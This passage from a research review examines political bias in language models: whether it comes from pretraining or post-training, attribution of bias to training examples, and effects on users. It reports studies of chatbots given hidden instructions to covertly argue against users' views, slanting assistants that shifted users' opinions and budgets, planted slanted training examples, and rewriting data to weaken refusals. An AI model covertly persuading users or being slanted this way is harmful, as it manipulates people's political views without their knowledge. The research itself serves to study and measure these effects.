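The models may also have learned to respond to style. If false statements contain "not" more often than true ones, and right-wing statements do too, a model could score right-wing statements lower because of their wording. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean didn't match that of the full models. Simple differences in wording are therefore an unlikely cause for those three,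 but a three-word model would miss other differences in style, such as a cautious tone.

GPT-3.5 wrote all the political test statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more reasonable or more factual, despite instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. If so, a reward model could prefer them without having any political lean of its own. Statements by politicians or campaigners from both sides would be a better test.

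Pretraining is the remaining possible source of the bias. Pythia may have learned to associate left-wing positions with factually accurate text, so that training it to reward accuracy also trains it to reward those positions. The results by topic fit this explanation only partly, because a general link between truth and the left would not produce such a mixture. The truthfulness-trained models favoured the left by 0.07 points on climate change, where scientific evidence bears on the dispute, but by 0.23 on labour unions, where no list of basic facts settles it. They favoured the right by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes.

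Training a control model with the labels swapped, so that it prefers the false statements, would help separate these explanations. If it leaned right, the lean would depend on truthfulness or something correlated with it. If it still leaned left, the cause would more likely be the base model or the test statements.

### The same preferences on different bases

Fulay and colleagues used a single family of base models, so they could not measure the base model's contribution. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model, training reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with the same settings and human preference data. They asked each reward model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared words about individual achievement,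 such as "success" and "freedom", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

The Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma ones did, and relationship words lower. The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of versions of the starting models that had only been through pretraining, so it was present before the starting models went through post-training.

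This experiment also varies the amount of data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 or more pairs from another collection, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, so that figure is not a general threshold. Two reward models from other developers kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

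Fulay and colleagues left the source of the bias open, and Christian and colleagues present their work as an answer. Their findings make pretraining a more plausible source of the political lean, but a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a position on the left–right scale. Testing Llama and Gemma reward models on the paired political statements would address the question more directly.

### Tracing a bias to single examples

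Cross-tuning compares whole datasets, while researchers use training data attribution to look for the individual examples responsible for a behaviour. In principle, they could remove one example, retrain the model and see how its answers change, but this would require a new training run for every example. Attribution methods instead estimate these changes from a single trained model.

The best-known method uses influence functions. Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first by 1 increases the log-probability of a conservative answer by 2, and raising the second by 1 increases it by 1. Giving one training example slightly more importance raises the first weight by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1. The example's estimated influence on the conservative answer is then 2 × 0.3 - 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Because the estimate is positive, more training on this example should make the answer more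 likely, and removing the example should make it less likely.

Influence functions also correct for how sharply the penalty on the rest of the training data rises when each weight moves. If it rises three times as sharply for the first weight, that weight moves by only 0.1, and the influence falls to 2 × 0.1 - 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In symbols, the influence is -∇f · H⁻¹∇L, where ∇f describes how each weight affects the answer, ∇L describes how each weight affects the penalty on the training example, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the penalty on the rest of the data rises as the weights move. H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

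The formula has weaknesses even before this approximation. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the penalty, which is rarely true of language models. It also predicts the effect of a tiny change in one example's importance, but removing a bias requires deleting hundreds or thousands of examples at once.

### Do the estimates identify the right examples?

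Chance affects attribution as well as training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Their method compares the spread of an example's effects over training, not only the average. To test it, they added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and answers, and tuned Llama 3.1 on the mixture. The 20% of examples that their method ranked highest included over 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% for an earlier method. Most of the roughly 210 highest-ranked examples were still ordinary LIMA examples, and about 30 were planted.

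The choice of attribution method also affects which training examples appear responsible for a bias. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Some methods use weight changes, as influence functions do, and others use the model's internal activity or the similarity between texts. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same kind and poorly between different kinds. A claim that certain documents caused a model's bias is therefore weak if it rests on one method.

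Because methods can agree and still be wrong, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked them against retraining. They trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. Either the removed sentences mattered for these questions or the difference was due to chance, which a single seed can't rule out. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern, compared with at most 35% for facts. Sentences ranked as influential for the fact that Paris is the capital of France often mentioned only Paris.

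Many of the other sentences were still loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the pattern in "the boy hurt himself". It is harder to tell which sentences contribute to a political lean than to a grammatical pattern or a fact, because a sentence could contribute through its topic, its tone or what it implies about the writer.

### Removing the examples and retraining

Removing training examples works well when someone has added the ones that cause the behavior on purpose. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or code with security flaws. Removing the most influential examples and retraining made the models much less likely to give malicious answers.

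An ordinary political lean proved much harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples from its developer's fine-tuning data. They measured seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, and used several attribution methods to rank the examples by their contribution to each. Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of random examples. Targeted removal did little more than random removal for the liberal lean and most other behaviours, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests.

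Bad methods don't fully explain the failure. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave in general. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
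| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shifts in the model's internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| A simple classifier reading that activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Influence functions, the method with the most theory behind it, were only slightly better than chance at reducing the behaviour. A language model that just read the examples did best. The methods that did reduce the behaviour still could not remove the liberal lean.

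Rosser and Lee suggest that the lean may be spread so thinly over the fine-tuning data that no small set of examples is responsible, or that the model may have acquired it earlier, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They favour the second explanation because training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean. This explanation is consistent with Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already in the model. Olmo 3 was also trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before fine-tuning, so a lean acquired by then need not have come from ordinary web pages.

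The experiment used adapters and about 1% of the developer's data. The resulting model gave usable answers only about half the time, compared with 98% for the released version, so a small change in its lean would have been hard to detect. In the main test, the researchers also removed at most a quarter of the examples, which would not be enough to eliminate the bias if most of the data contributed a little to it.

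### Rewriting the examples instead

Deleting a fine-tuning example may have little effect, because the remaining examples may teach the same thing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting examples with rewriting them, measuring how each changed whether four open models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. The study used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each model. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers, either to decline or to give an answer, moved the models strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

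The results for harmful requests showed a similar contrast. On one safety test, a model scored 0.84 after ordinary training and 0.83 after training without the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal. Rewriting those examples to encourage compliance reduced the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples reduced it to 0.63. On another test, the choice of which examples to rewrite hardly mattered, and the two scores were 0.33 and 0.35.

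Attribution can therefore help someone choose where to insert a new behaviour, even when it fails to predict the effect of deletion. This is equally useful for correcting a model and for slanting one, although Luo and colleagues did not test political views. However, a successful insertion does not show where the original behaviour came from. If rewriting a neutral answer about taxes makes a model conservative, the new answer caused the change, and the old one may have had nothing to do with the model's previous lean.

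## Does the lean of released models come from pretraining or from later training?

Two recent studies of released models point to different stages of training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025, revised 2026) found that models' political stances closely match their training text and that the match already exists after pretraining. Bladon and Bent compared base models with the chat models built from them and concluded that bias for and against countries originates in post-training. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies cover different issues and their measures respond to different kinds of change.

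### Political text in the training data

Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training data does not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (an open model from Abu Dhabi) and Pythia. They drew random samples of up to 474,000 documents from each collection, leaving out sources of code and mathematics. Only Olmo 3 also had public post-training data.

Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was not, the document counted as partisan. If one was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used.

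| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, second round of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

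On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were partisan, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. However, the political text in the post-training data leans further left.

The researchers checked the labels against 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its labels are right with how many articles of each kind it finds, was 0.73 out of 1. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest as neutral. If it misses the same shares in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, the true left-to-right ratio there is about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

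Mistakes in the other direction could matter too, because about 94% of those documents are neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up a quarter of the documents it labelled left-leaning. The news articles can't show how often this happens, because most neutral web pages are about subjects such as programming or sport and are easier to recognise than neutral political news.

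As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 85% of these articles came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so the result mostly reflects which outlets they included.

Some of the left-leaning documents counted in the fine-tuning data's ratio of 6.28 may be examples of an assistant declining to insult a group of people, which the developer would have included for safety. Recurring topics among the partisan documents in that data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "inclusive". Training on these examples could still move a model to the left, even if nobody chose them for their politics.

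### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policies, four left-leaning, such as a larger welfare state, and four right-leaning, such as stricter limits on migration. They used GPT-5.4 mini to classify whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The stance score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. In Falcon's data, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 622/1,056, or 0.59.

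To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. They then correlated each model's eight scores with the eight scores of its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a dataset.

Those seven pairings are not independent, because five involve versions of Olmo 3 and two of those five use the same preference data. The correlations are also calculated across only eight issues, so their confidence intervals are wide. Falcon's correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's is 0.66, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero.

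A model's stances may correlate highly with those in a collection of text mainly because both lean the same way. Suppose the text scores +0.5 on all four left-leaning policies and -0.5 on all four right-leaning ones. A model scores +0.2, +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8 on the left-leaning policies and -0.2, -0.4, -0.6 and -0.8 on the right-leaning ones. The correlation is 0.91, even though the text's scores don't predict which of the model's stances are stronger. Almost any left-leaning model would correlate well with almost any left-leaning text.

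The pretraining collections also contain similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between collections and 0.997 between Falcon's and Pythia's data. Falcon's answers would therefore fit Pythia's data about as well as Falcon's own. A correlation between a model's answers and its training data cannot show that the model got its stances from that particular data, and Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

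They also note that the correlation for Olmo 3 is already 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model and rises only to 0.96 after fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that pretraining establishes the match. But a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the stances, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning tripled all eight of a model's scores.

The direction of the stances is better evidence that the lean comes from pretraining. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned weakly in the same direction as the finished assistant, though on two of the eight issues its stance was not clearly different from zero. Post-training therefore probably did not create the lean from nothing. It is hard to say how much post-training added, because its data leans the same way as the pretraining data.

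### Base and chat versions on disputes between countries

Bladon and Bent kept the pretraining fixed by comparing the base and chat versions of the same model. They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each scenario describes a dispute between two countries from a set of eight. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether it was there by mistake.

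A model might favor whichever country is defending itself, or whichever is named first. Each type of scenario therefore has two versions with the roles reversed, so the country named first is the aggressor in one and the defender in the other.

Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries and asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preference switched in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. A 50% threshold would have kept 75 scenarios, and the effects would have had the same directions.

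The table gives the log-odds of favouring China for the Chinese models, with English prompts. Zero is neutral.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Chat version | Odds of favouring China multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | -0.15 | +2.91 | 21 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | -1.47 | -0.10 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | -0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | -0.47 | -0.72 | 0.8 |

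Qwen's score rose by 3.06, which multiplied the odds that it would side with China by about 21 (e^3.06). Those odds went from slightly below even to about 18 to 1.

Six of the seven models, all except Yi, moved toward their developer's country or region. The three Western models are counted here because they moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04, whether or not they favoured their own country. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, scored -1.46 on France when asked in English and favoured France only when asked in French (+0.45). Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

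Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur with probability 0.125. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. The six include GLM, whose base version Bladon and Bent excluded from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and the first probability rises to 0.22. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that post-training changed Qwen than that it generally moves models towards their makers' side.

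GLM was excluded because its base version had by far the strongest preferences of any base model, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already mixed instructions and answers into the base training, but they could not check this. If they are wrong, GLM is one model of the seven that had a clear preference after pretraining, and post-training largely removed it.

### Does a neutral score mean a neutral base model?

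A base model that gives A and B equal probability may have no preference between the countries, or it may have failed to connect the letters with the countries because nobody has trained it to answer questions. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot rule out the second explanation. Their best reply is that the test detects a strong preference in Qwen's chat version, but this shows only that the test works on a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

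Their own results suggest that the base models were not entirely neutral. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved all seven base models towards China, by 0.32 on average. If language made no difference, all seven would move the same way less than 2% of the time. Most of the shifts are small, and the two largest come from GLM and from Mistral, whose base version hardly ever answered A or B. Claude's translations may also have changed the slant of the scenarios. Still, if a base model does link the Chinese language with answers that favour China, the link most likely comes from pretraining.

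Researchers can get more usable answers from a base model by giving it examples. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind OpinionGPT) used a questionnaire that members of the Swiss parliament had filled in. The researchers showed a model one politician's answers to 60 questions and had it predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeated this for all the politicians and subtracted the real share of "yes" answers from the average predicted probability of "yes".

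Post-training changed most of these scores only modestly, but it reversed some. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters overestimated agreement that one parent should stay at home with a child by 21 percentage points, and the chat version underestimated it by 27. Post-training also raised the 8-billion-parameter version's average error from 13 points to 29. One limit of the method is that a model's predictions of Swiss politicians' views may differ from the views it expresses when given no examples. Another is that the Olmo base model answered "no" to everything.

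*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. Afterward, the two versions' internal activity also matched on other subjects, but differed sharply on politically sensitive topics about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap after the same procedure. This supports Bladon and Bent's result for Qwen without relying on multiple-choice answers.

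Neither experiment shows that Alibaba wanted a model that takes China's side. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which could affect a model's answers on related subjects. But 01.AI is also a Chinese company, and its model moved the other way.

The preference is also weaker when Qwen is asked to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Its log-odds for China were then +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. Its final choices were almost evenly split, because it usually picked option B regardless of which country that was. The 21-fold increase therefore applies to forced choices, and users who ask for an explanation would see a smaller effect.

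### Comparing answers across languages

Companies such as OpenAI release neither their base models nor their training data, so outsiders have to find the source of a model's lean indirectly. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, used the fact that some languages are spoken mainly in one country. Most Polish text comes from Poland, where opinion on abortion is fairly conservative, and most Swedish text comes from Sweden, where it is liberal. If a model gives more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish, the difference probably comes from the training text.

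The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each language. Two people then labelled every answer as liberal or not.

| Language | Liberal answers, GPT-3.5 | Liberal answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43% | 57% |
| English | 49% | 96% |
| Swedish | 53% | 67% |

The gap between Polish and Swedish was 10 percentage points in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Walker and Timoneda attribute this gap to the training text. They think GPT-4's answers were further left because of OpenAI's later efforts to control them. The English answers moved most, and Walker and Timoneda believe OpenAI concentrated those efforts on English. A second test gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 opposed Catalan independence in 31% of its answers in Catalan and 61% in Spanish. For GPT-4, the figures were 9% and 39%.

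The language gap is reasonable evidence that pretraining matters, although each issue had only one prompt, and a slight difference in the prompt's connotations between Polish and Swedish could explain some of the gap. The evidence about post-training is weaker. Walker and Timoneda write that only OpenAI's filtering can explain the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but GPT-4 also had newer and different training data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of post-training as comparing a base model with its own chat version would.

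Training in one language can also change a model's answers in others. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested 15 multilingual models and analysed the six that answered most consistently. Their overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian, even though public opinion differs between the countries concerned. Preference training two of the models in English alone then shifted their answers almost equally in all five languages. This could explain why GPT-4 moved to the left in Polish and Swedish as well as in English. Since a model may apply what it learned in one language to all of them, pretraining could have affected its stance even if that stance is the same in every language.

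Waight and colleagues applied the language comparison much more widely. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English, then had research assistants compare the translated answers without knowing the original language of each. The research assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. The researchers then studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to attribute to post-training, because American companies have no obvious reason to favour governments that control their press.

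### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the issues tested. People argue constantly online about welfare, migration and the environment, so a base model's training data includes many documents that favor one side. Bladon and Bent's test uses invented scenarios and leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which existing text is most clearly partisan. A base model therefore has less relevant training text to draw on when it chooses between two countries in a made-up border incident.

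Pretraining can affect a model's answers about countries when the text takes sides. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese web text and found that 1.64% of the documents, about 3.1 million, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the data. State media can make up even more of the text in smaller languages, with up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

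Waight and colleagues showed in a training experiment that Llama 2 gave more favourable answers about China's government after extra pretraining on scripted news, and that ordinary post-training in English did not remove the effect. Bladon and Bent's conclusion that geopolitical bias originates in post-training is therefore too broad. It fits Qwen's judgements about disputes between countries, but not every model's answers about governments and leaders.

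The two studies' measures would also give different answers about the same model. Suppose a base model leans weakly in the same direction as its training data on each of eight issues, and post-training makes every stance five times as strong. The correlation with the data is the same before and after post-training, so by Ceron and colleagues' measure the lean was already in the base model. By Bladon and Bent's measure, the base model would be nearly neutral and the chat model strongly biased, so the lean would seem to come from post-training. In this example, pretraining set the direction of the lean and post-training set most of its strength. Olmo 3's results on domestic politics look much like this.

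Bladon and Bent's test with invented countries shows how pretraining and post-training can combine. Qwen's chat version favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese (+0.88), and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English (-1.03). Mistral's chat version did the reverse. A model most likely learns in pretraining which names sound Chinese. The researchers did not report whether the base versions were also neutral about these names, but if they were, post-training attached a preference to an existing association.

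### When post-training keeps an earlier lean and when it erases it

Post-training does not always strengthen a model's existing lean. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training three base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

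Fine-tuning exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. For example, when 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the models gave the Democratic answer to more than 70% of the questions on which they matched either party. Answers to questions outside the training data moved in the same direction, but less. Having the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration but not the lean.

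This makes the skew in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data more important than its small amount of political text suggests. Among the partisan documents, 86% lean left, a ratio of 6.28 to 1. But only 2.6% of all documents are partisan, and probably few of those directly answer opinion questions, so the exaggeration in Olmo 3 could be much smaller than in the experiment.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a party preference from Llama 3.1. A second round of fine-tuning on evenly balanced answers brought the model close to an even split, no matter how partisan it had been. But preference training with DPO on the same answers left it close to where it had started. With DPO, strongly partisan models reached an even split only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. The original preference came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, however, and a lean learned from trillions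 of words of pretraining text may be harder to remove.

Other researchers have tracked models through each stage of post-training, and their results differ. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set a model's stances and that preference training changed them little. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that Olmo 3.1's preference for harmless options barely changed during fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. A related Olmo model built for reasoning went through the same stages without the jump. The difference probably came from the content of the preference data, which compared chat answers for the first model and contrasted strong with weak reasoning for the second.

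## What happens when models with a built-in viewpoint are used?

A viewpoint in a model's weights can matter even if nobody asks the model for an opinion. Developers build tools on language models, such as filters that remove abusive posts from a website, and a slanted filter may make more mistakes about some groups than about others.

### Detectors built on partisan models

Feng and colleagues tested this with four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa that they had made by continued pretraining. They fine-tuned each version to recognise hate speech and false claims, using the same labelled examples and settings, so the four differed only in the partisan text they had seen earlier.

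The four hate-speech detectors were about equally good overall. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless posts, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8% on one dataset and from 89.3% to 90.2% on another. A detector built on the original RoBERTa got 88.7% and 90.3%. But the partisan detectors' scores differed according to whom the posts were about:

| Target of the posts | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
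|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning detectors did better than both right-leaning ones on posts about Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and women. Feng and colleagues also report that the right-leaning detectors did better on hate speech against men and white people. For men, this is true only of the detector trained on right-leaning news. The one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score of all. Most of the gaps are one or two points. Overall scores varied by up to 0.7 points between runs, and scores for a single group probably vary more because they are based on fewer posts.

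A mistake by a detector with a built-in viewpoint may not come from that viewpoint. Both left-leaning detectors missed a joke that portrayed priests as child abusers, and both right-leaning ones caught it. The detector built on the original RoBERTa also missed it, so the left-leaning text did not introduce the mistake.

The detectors' overall accuracy differed more on false claims. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% and 87.8% for the left-leaning detectors and 86.5% and 86.0% for the right-leaning ones, compared with 88.8% for the original. The detector trained on left-leaning news averaged 91.2 on items from five right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News, and 87.0 on items from five left-leaning ones, such as CNN. Feng and colleagues report the opposite pattern for right-leaning detectors. The scores for all five right-leaning outlets match fractions with denominators below 30, such as 14 out of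 17 for the Washington Times, so the samples may be very small.

Combining the four detectors raised balanced accuracy to 90.2% and 91.8% on the two hate-speech datasets and to 90.9% on false claims, one or two points above the best single partisan detector on each. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the mixture of perspectives, but combining models often improves accuracy by cancelling out their random errors. A fair test would compare these results with those from four combined detectors that had no partisan training.

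### Writing with a slanted assistant

Three experiments have measured how slanted models affect the people who use them. In all three, the researchers gave an ordinary model hidden instructions instead of training a viewpoint into it, so the results are only indirect evidence of the effects of a trained-in viewpoint.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3. Hidden prompts steered the model towards arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

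People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect extended to a survey taken after writing, in which 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

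Some people may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant's effect on the text was larger among those who took less than 160 seconds, at 0.38 on a scale from -1 to +1. But it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

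The control group had no assistant, so the experiment can't show how a balanced assistant would have affected people. The slant clearly mattered, though, because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether the change lasted.

### Talking to a liberal or conservative chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied conversations instead of writing suggestions. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the slant by adding hidden text before each message, including instructions on how to treat the specific topic.

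Participants first discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative chatbot made Democrats more supportive than the neutral one did, and the liberal chatbot made both parties less supportive. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on these topics because the neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left. Using an ordinary chatbot as the neutral comparison can therefore hide part of a slanted chatbot's effect.

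In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services, and the chatbot commented on their draft budget. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

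Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people were influenced less than those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't reduce its influence, because the sample was small and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't. The experiment also measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

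### Eight weeks of covert argument

Both experiments required people to discuss a topic on which the model was slanted, which ordinary users may rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own chatbot platform and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they assigned some participants to a version instructed, through its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

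| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | -1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to promote basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to every version of the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

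The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the difference. Among people who received them because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with sentences mentioning basic income totaling about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably contributes too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. The covert effect appeared larger among people who had a conversation where the topic could come up within a day of the survey, although Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal.

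An earlier test on the same platform supports the idea that people have to discuss a topic for a chatbot to shift their opinions on it. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media, the subject Jakesch and colleagues had used, with either a favourable or a balanced chatbot. The favourable one shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for their favourable assistant. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10. A slanted chatbot can therefore have a lasting effect without arguing openly, if users spend time on the subject.

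### How good a stand-in is an instruction?

A trained-in viewpoint might reach users more often than the covert instruction did. Tuning on one topic often shifts a model's answers on others, so the slant could appear in conversations about taxes, crime and schools as well as basic income. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But the slant in each conversation might be milder, because a model that has learned a newspaper's outlook has not been told to persuade anyone.

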